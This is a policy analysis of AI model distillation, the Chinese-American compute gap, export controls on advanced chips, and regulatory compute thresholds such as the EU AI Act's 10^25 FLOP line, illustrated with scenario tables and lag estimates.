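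The student saves compute because it doesn't have to search for good answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that reinforcement learning can take hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 attempts to find one good solution. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so a student of the same size can train on the good solution with less than 1/300 of the compute the search took. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that a team can pay for one expensive query, keep the answer and use it repeatedly, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

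### How much compute it saves

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT. A developer must already have BERT to make this saving.

In 2025 DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to distill its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The table gives scores from Epoch AI on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

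| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the largest student on one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule for estimating training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. But the smaller figure includes only the compute needed to add a skill to a good model, because Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen2.5.

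The saving also depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest student's scores suggest that MATH is the less informative test. The student gets 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but does little better than chance on GPQA, where guessing earns 25%.

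There is less evidence on how much compute distillation saves across many tests. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

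A threefold saving could explain most or all of the factor of 1.3 to 3.1 in the Chinese record that the chip shortage does not explain. But American companies also distil their own models, and some keep strong models in-house to write training data, so distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that followers gain more from it than leaders do.

### Starting from open weights

DeepSeek's experiment also relied on another company's compute, because the students began as Alibaba's open-weight models. Similarly, a developer that downloads DeepSeek-V3 starts with the result of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. Training it on another 100 billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% as much. The developer can also see the probabilities the model assigns to all possible next tokens, which makes the original form of distillation possible.

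Some projects train an open model on answers from a closed one. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this with Qwen2.5. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

Open weights save the most compute when many developers would otherwise repeat the same work. If five Chinese companies build on one open model instead of each pretraining a similar one, they avoid four large training runs. But building on other developers' open models does little for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is already the best open model. Open weights also benefit developers outside China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products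 on Chinese open models.

A follower also can't control whether other developers keep releasing open weights. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed at first and release open versions eventually.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

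Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models without permission. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month, and Google described one case with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

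Lambert estimates that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers at a comparable stage of training. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for export controls. The argument is only partly convincing, because training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 3% of the model's pretraining compute. But a developer needs far more chips to make a student model good enough to learn from the answers, and to continue its training afterwards.

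The American government took up the issue in April. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to share intelligence with AI companies and help them develop defences, in a memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare's writers doubted the memo would worry Chinese developers. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

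On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling other developers' models. MeriTalk reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training costs left out the cost of distilled data.

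China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

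The volume of copied text doesn't show how much distillation helped. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. The public evidence fits the second view better. Even without distillation, shared progress in methods and growth in compute would keep a country with a seventh of the compute only about nine months behind, so distillation accounts for at most a few months of catching up.

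### Can a student pass its teacher?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise claims that a student can never be more capable than its teacher.

A distilled model can surpass its teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A student can also learn from several teachers, train only on answers that pass a check, and then improve through reinforcement learning. None of the Qwen students in the table beat R1, but DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning after distillation. Followers still have difficulty passing a leader this way, because the leader can use the same methods with more chips and with teachers it hasn't released.

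A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student either, and sometimes a teacher's answers make the student worse. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that the developers of leading open training recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller teacher often works better.

### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

Distillation can replace less of the work in reinforcement learning, because the student model learns from its own attempts. Another model's solution may contain steps the student would never take, and it doesn't show which of the student's habits lead to failure. The developer therefore has to run the student to generate these attempts, which Lambert says takes most of the compute in this stage.

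This limits the total saving. Reflection used more chip time for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining. If a follower needs half its compute for reinforcement learning and can't reduce that amount, eliminating all its other compute would only halve the total.

Distilled answers can still reduce the computing power needed for reinforcement learning by helping the model reach its first successes. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that this is their main use and that developers can do without them. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model with no distilled examples of reasoning. This worked, although the process was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly.

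A teacher model can also write new tasks or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that this helped much, because there were very few samples and grading by AI is unreliable.

Chinese developers seem to want American models' outputs most for training AI agents to do long tasks, such as changing a large program. Anthropic says MiniMax and Moonshot both concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Lambert thinks Claude's outputs were unusually valuable for training on such work because no other model handled it quite as well. In a February 2026 paper described by AsiaOne, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several programming agents. None of these accounts measures how much compute the developers saved. Copied examples also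 don't supply the varied practice environments and reliable checks that Millidge considers the harder part of reinforcement learning.

### When the newest models are withheld

A company can make distillation harder by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers. The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of s, losing it adds ln s / ln(g × h) years to the lag. With methods improving threefold a year and compute growing fourfold, the delay is about three months for a twofold saving, five for a threefold saving and 11 for a tenfold one. This delay would occur once, and the lag would keep growing only if the follower's compute also grew more slowly than the leader's.

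The real delay should be shorter if followers can still learn from older models or find other sources of data. Millidge notes that American developers pay human experts for worked solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could write them. Chinese developers prefer to distil because it is much cheaper and easier. Interconnected expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have their own data.

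The first signs of such a setback appeared in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's account of a partial cause, and large training runs are often late. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

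Since November 19, an American rule has also required licences for giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centres, which makes the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the safeguards and the licence rule together could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027.

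Companies can make distillation harder while still offering their models. Anthropic is developing ways to detect distillation and to make Claude's outputs less useful for training rival models without making them worse for ordinary customers. Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their models, and that they are unlikely to give up those sales. Blocking distillation would be far harder than restricting chip shipments.

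### Does copying data explain fast catching up?

Patel argues that followers get close to the leaders within months because data drive most AI progress. Anyone with access to a model can distil data from it, but its answers don't reveal its design or the tricks its developers used in training. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those tricks mattered most.

The premise about data has some support. In experiments by Han and a different Patel, better text brought a larger gain than better training recipes. The first Patel's view would also help explain why Amazon's Ergo trails Chinese open models despite Amazon's many chips, though one company's weak model could have many other causes. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that distillation accounts for a meaningful share of the Chinese models' advantage over American open ones.

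Fast catching up is weaker evidence for the importance of data, because training methods spread too. Developers publish papers, researchers change jobs, and rivals know where to look once they hear that something works. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design got fairly close to matching the system, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1, some with several times less training compute. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying o1's reasoning, which would fit Patel's account, but the version of R1 trained without distilled examples shows that DeepSeek could also use the method on its own.

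Even if data are the main source of progress, followers can get them without distillation, by buying expert work or using compute to generate and check their own solutions. Patel himself describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to find good data. A follower that distils the results therefore benefits from the leader's chips as well as its data.

Distillation can substitute for a developer's own chips, but someone else has to train the stronger model first and let others use it. It is most useful to a developer that wants an existing ability, and for that purpose it may be equivalent to several times the developer's own compute. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen2.5 on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

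## Scenario studies: what tighter chip export controls would achieve

In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese AI developers' rental of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, one of the main ways they still used such chips. The effect of tighter controls depends on how much computing power they remove and how much of that loss Chinese developers can make up by other means.

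### The rules at the start of December 2026

American rules already required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, just as they did for sales to the company itself. The rule on subsidiaries dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed it in May. But a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

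The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on November 19. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. Officials decide on licence applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

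The duty starts at a combined 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3, they would take five months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and about 60 years to finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

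The threshold therefore rules out leading training runs but still allows research. In Barnett's study of 36 innovations, about half needed no more than eight H100s. A company could also spread its experiments over several data centres, which count as one only if they share work over a network.

The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

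Businesses reacted quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that banks paused loans for data centres, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

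Direct sales to China fall under a separate policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed in January. Officials now consider applications to sell chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, where they previously presumed refusal. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Sales of each chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment.

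China also requires licences to import the chips. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s had arrived, and that each approved company could have up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping in November. According to Reuters in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt but said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25. If each chip cost $30,000, that was about 80,000 chips, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre.

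### Two policies, four outcomes

Rhodium Group published two scenarios on December 2. In one, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of the total available to Chinese firms.

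| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from sixfold to 12-fold. The H200 licences can explain only a small part of this, because 80,000 chips are about 3% of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. Renting and smuggling matter much more. Earlier estimates put renting at about a million H100-equivalents and smuggling at about 660,000. Nanos and colleagues calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough power for about 1.2 million H100s.

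American officials can't take back smuggled chips already running in Chinese data centres, but enforcement can still work by stopping new supply. If Chinese companies' computing power stays the same while the American stock doubles, the gap doubles.

By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leads to the same fivefold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth. If strict enforcement caused the fast growth, it would gain the United States nothing by 2030, although the gap would be wider in earlier years.

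Rhodium Group considers a muddled path between the two policies most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of its technology advisers keeps shifting. There are already signs of this. In the same month as the new rule on renting, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delayed until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Congress may go further than the administration. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) mentions bills on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and on tracking where chips go.

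### From a gap in chips to a lag in ability

The formula ln k / ln(g × h) converts these gaps into the follower's time lag. Here k is the gap in compute, g the yearly improvement in methods and h the yearly growth in the leader's compute. The formula works even if the follower's compute grows at a different rate, as long as k is measured on the date in question. The calculation assumes that each side's largest training runs are proportional to its total compute.

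The first row of the table uses the same values as before, with methods improving threefold a year and compute growing fourfold. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | 3-fold gap | 5-fold | 7-fold | 12-fold | 17-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have the same methods | 5 months | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| American compute only doubles each year | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
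| Chinese developers need a third of the compute, through distillation or better methods | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Under the first row's assumptions, doubling the gap from sixfold to 12-fold adds 3.3 months to the lag. In 2030, strict enforcement makes the lag about two and a half months longer than under the transactional policy if Chinese chip production grows quickly, and about six months longer if it grows slowly.

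Methods that work better in larger training runs would lengthen these lags. If half of the yearly improvement came from such methods, a tenfold gap in compute would have the effect of a 25-fold gap, and every lag in the first row would be 40% longer.

Forecasts in the press are in the same range. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on November 27 that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Chinese developers are now about four to six and a half months behind, so adding 3.3 months for a doubled gap in computing power gives seven to ten months. Losing a threefold saving from distillation would add another five months. A forecast of nine months therefore implies that at least one of the two measures will work only partly.

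All four rows assume that Chinese developers can use whatever methods American developers discover. Suppose instead that for three years they have to find every new method themselves, with as many researchers as American companies but a twelfth of the compute. The next table uses the equal-weights formula from the introduction, where σ measures how easily researchers can replace compute, and assumes that methods improve in proportion to research output.

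| σ | Chinese research output, relative to American | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 45% | 21 months |
| 1 | 29% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 15% | 25 months |

Losing access to American methods adds 9 to 13 months to the 12-month lag, a much larger effect than that of doubling the gap in chips. The value of σ changes the result by less than five months. The result therefore depends most on whether methods keep spreading, which chip controls don't directly affect. Methods have spread easily so far, so a complete cut-off is unlikely, but leading American companies already keep many of theirs secret.

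### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

Some critics argue that export controls make Chinese developers stronger. "Scarcity fosters innovation," John Villasenor wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. On this view, a shortage of chips forces Chinese companies to find efficient ways to train models, and China will still have those methods once it can make leading chips itself.

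A shortage does change what developers work on, as DeepSeek's memory-saving methods show. But for controls to backfire, efficiency would have to rise by more than the gap in compute, and the Chinese record doesn't support this. The chip shortage leaves a factor of at most 3.1 in that record unexplained. On the generous assumption that all of it is extra efficiency caused by a sevenfold gap, and that efficiency keeps responding in the same way, each further doubling of the gap would make Chinese developers about 1.5 times as efficient. Strict enforcement would then still widen the gap in effective compute by a third and add 1.4 months to the lag, instead of 3.3.

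Even that probably overstates the benefit of scarcity, because some of the factor comes from distillation, and because American rivals can use the methods Chinese developers publish.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a different objection to Villasenor. It argues that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported AI chips, companies would sell theirs, and universities would produce a growing share of new algorithms. The essay finds the opposite in all three cases.

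This shows that companies want more compute, but a shortage could still make them more efficient and so partly offset the loss. China also doesn't fit the point about tariffs well, because Beijing has limited H200 imports through its own licences. It seems to accept a worse shortage now in order to build up its chip industry, which doesn't imply that it thinks a shortage improves its models.

IAPS also argues that efficiency makes compute more useful. When algorithms improve, developers train larger models and offer them to more people at lower prices, instead of using fewer chips. Spending on compute has risen along with efficiency over the past decade, which supports this argument.

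Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily widen the lead of the side with more chips. Suppose one side has 12 units of compute and the other has one, and a new method makes both three times as efficient. They now have 36 and three units of effective compute. The difference has grown from 11 units to 33, but the ratio is still 12 to one, and the lag in months depends on the ratio. The lead grows only if the new method works better at larger scale, as the Transformer did, or if the absolute amount of effective compute is what matters, as it is for the number of users a company can serve.

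### Does it breed self-reliance?

According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology figures argue that tighter controls would also speed up China's progress towards making its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American ones.

This argument holds only if looser controls would slow Chinese chipmaking. Beijing's conduct suggests they would slow it only a little. It restricted purchases of the H200 when Washington was willing to allow them, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy is muddled. Controls on finished chips send more orders to Huawei, which could pay for new factories. But Huawei's lack of the best chipmaking machines holds it back more than a lack of customers does. Controls on those machines therefore strongly affect whether the gap in 2030 is 17-fold or fivefold.

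Renting chips to Chinese companies is also more likely to keep China dependent than selling them. An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer in a day, while a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working for years. This favours Rhodium Group's transactional scenario over a return to large H200 sales. That scenario still requires the US government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting, or Chinese companies would have little reason to use a supplier that Washington can control.

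### Chips for users and agents

Training models with less computing power doesn't remove the need for chips, because a model also needs computing power every time someone uses it. China's official figure for token use in March 2026 was 140 trillion a day. If the average model had as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, that use would take about 10^25 FLOP a day, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining.

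At the speed Meta reached in training, that work would keep about 350,000 H100s busy around the clock. The actual number could be lower, because services reuse some earlier calculations and many models are smaller. It could also be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when serving users than in training, and companies need spare capacity for busy hours.

A developer that loses chips has to serve fewer users or do less training and research. Suppose that American companies have 600 units of compute and Chinese companies have 100, and that each side uses half to serve users. If strict enforcement cuts the Chinese companies to 50 units, serving all their current users would leave nothing for training and research. The table shows how much they would have left if they served fewer users, and how far they would lag behind American companies that still used 300 units for training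 and research.

| Cut in service to Chinese users | Left for training and research | Gap in training and research compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 units | 30-fold | 16 months |
| 50% | 25 units | 12-fold | 12 months |
| 80% | 40 units | 7.5-fold | 10 months |

Chinese companies could therefore protect much of their research, but only by turning away most of their users and giving up the revenue. Publishing a model's parameters lets foreign users run it on their own chips, but brings in less money than selling access.

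AI agents make the shortage worse because an agent that works on a program for hours reads and writes far more tokens than a model that answers one question. With equally good models of the same size, a country with a twelfth of the computing power can run only about a twelfth as many agents at once. Distillation and better data could give it a model as good as its rival's, but they would let it run more copies only if they also reduced the computing power each copy needs. IAPS expects that computing power may eventually be directly convertible into many kinds of intellectual work, in which case a shortage of chips would act like a shortage of skilled labour.

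The November rule reflects this concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep Chinese companies from running, as well as training, advanced models on rented American chips, and cites uses such as cyber-espionage and weapons development.

### If AI soon automates AI research

The dispute over controls is partly about timing. Rhodium Group says full automation of AI research, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the first country to achieve this could gain a decisive lead. They argue that the United States has only a limited time, perhaps months, to use its advantage in compute. Huang and others who oppose tighter controls see automated research as one more step in the normal development of AI.

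If full automation arrives in 2027, Chinese chip factories that open in 2030 will come too late to affect who achieves it first, and the relevant choice is between a sevenfold and a 12-fold US advantage. If it arrives around 2030, strict enforcement could leave the United States with a fivefold to 17-fold advantage. The argument about self-reliance is therefore stronger the later automation arrives.

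Automating AI research could also make a given gap in chips more important, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips too. Suppose that methods in the leading country improve 30-fold a year once AI does the research, that each side's research progresses in proportion to its compute, and that neither side learns from the other. After six months, a 12-fold gap in compute would grow to a 57-fold gap in effective compute, and a sevenfold gap would grow to a 30-fold one. The lag in months would then be a poor measure of how far behind the follower is, because the leader would advance much further each month. For the 12-fold gap, the lag would grow only from 12 months to 14.

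This example is close to a worst case for the follower, because it ignores duplicated work among the leader's many AI researchers. The follower could also steal or copy methods, or distil the leader's models if the leader sells access to them.

Those who favour strict controls add that automated research may be dangerous enough to justify limiting the speed of AI development, and that the United States can slow down only if China does too. Suppose that American companies stopped advancing, while Chinese methods kept improving threefold a year and Chinese compute kept growing fourfold. By the lag formula, Chinese developers would close a sevenfold gap in nine months and a 12-fold gap in 12 months. If controls also stopped Chinese compute from growing, closing the 12-fold gap would take 2.3 years. Holding down the growth of a rival's compute therefore gives a country much more time to be careful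 than widening the gap once.

But such controls take time to work. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February to get licences, and chips already in China will keep running. If full automation is only a few months away, most of the effect of the November rule would come too late.

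## Policy analysis: how long compute thresholds and monitoring stay useful

A compute threshold stops working against a particular danger once a training run below the threshold can produce that danger, even if export controls keep rivals far behind.

### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave that figure in July 2026. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

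The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now examine models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year, including the rules on AI in hiring and credit, but it left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

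A model above the 10^25 line is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. The criteria for designation in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data.

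AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Enforceable since August 2026 |
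| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A public report on each new model and incident reports within 15 days; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, for companies with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

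Congress could still override the state laws, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by September. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All three states let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

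### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how rising efficiency affects developers of different sizes. Its measure of efficiency, the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute, reflects both cheaper chips and better algorithms. The cost of training a program to label 93% of a standard set of pictures correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

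Such progress makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy better performance, so the largest developers can achieve higher performance than before (the performance effect).

For example, suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that the compute needed falls threefold a year. A leading company can use 10^26 FLOP, a smaller company 10^25 and a university group 10^23. If these amounts don't change, the leader can have the ability now, the smaller company in 2.1 years and the university group in 6.3 years. But by the time the smaller company gets there, the leader can do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^27 at the start, and may have found abilities that nobody else has.

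A compute threshold is more useful for detecting new abilities than for limiting the spread of existing ones. New abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, which the threshold covers, so a government can learn about them early. Later, developers below the threshold can reproduce them. Pilz and colleagues argue that the period before this happens is critical for preparing defences, and they want large developers to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find.

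Compute thresholds and monitoring may not stay useful for long. The best open-weight models are only about four to six and a half months behind the best closed ones, and once a company publishes a model's parameters, others can use its abilities without a large training run. Some dangers may also appear first in small, specialised models. Pilz and colleagues mention the protein model AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3.

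The largest developers also lose their advantage where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing to that task. A brief on "meek models" from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that diminishing returns will bring cheaply trained models close to the best ones in general.

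Whether the leader's advantage shrinks as compute grows depends on how one measures ability. Suppose one developer has a tenth of the leader's compute. If effective compute rises a thousandfold for both, the absolute difference between their losses shrinks by 70% under the Chinchilla law with both exponents at 0.35, which supports the MIT argument. On METR's measure, however, ten times the compute lets an AI agent complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If that relationship holds, the leader's advantage doesn't shrink. The ability to complete long tasks is closer to what worries governments than small differences in predicting text, so there is still a case for watching the largest training runs.

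### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, released that year, as the first model to exceed that amount. The largest training runs now use about 50 times as much. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

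The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for this year, but as of April the Commission had not committed to a change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

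A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to monitor the newest abilities. If methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fourfold, the formula for a developer trailing a moving leader puts a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP about 19 months behind the frontier, and one trained with 10^26 FLOP about eight months behind. Each year that a threshold stays fixed, the lag for new models trained at that threshold grows by almost seven months, and the rules cover more models that are far behind the frontier.

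If the aim is to keep a particular ability under supervision, the threshold has to fall over time. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over the European threshold's amount of compute, but five months later DeepSeek-V3 matched it with well under that amount. A threshold that is too high for this aim can still be too low for another, and much of the disagreement over revising it comes from people having different aims.

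### How quickly an ability slips below the line

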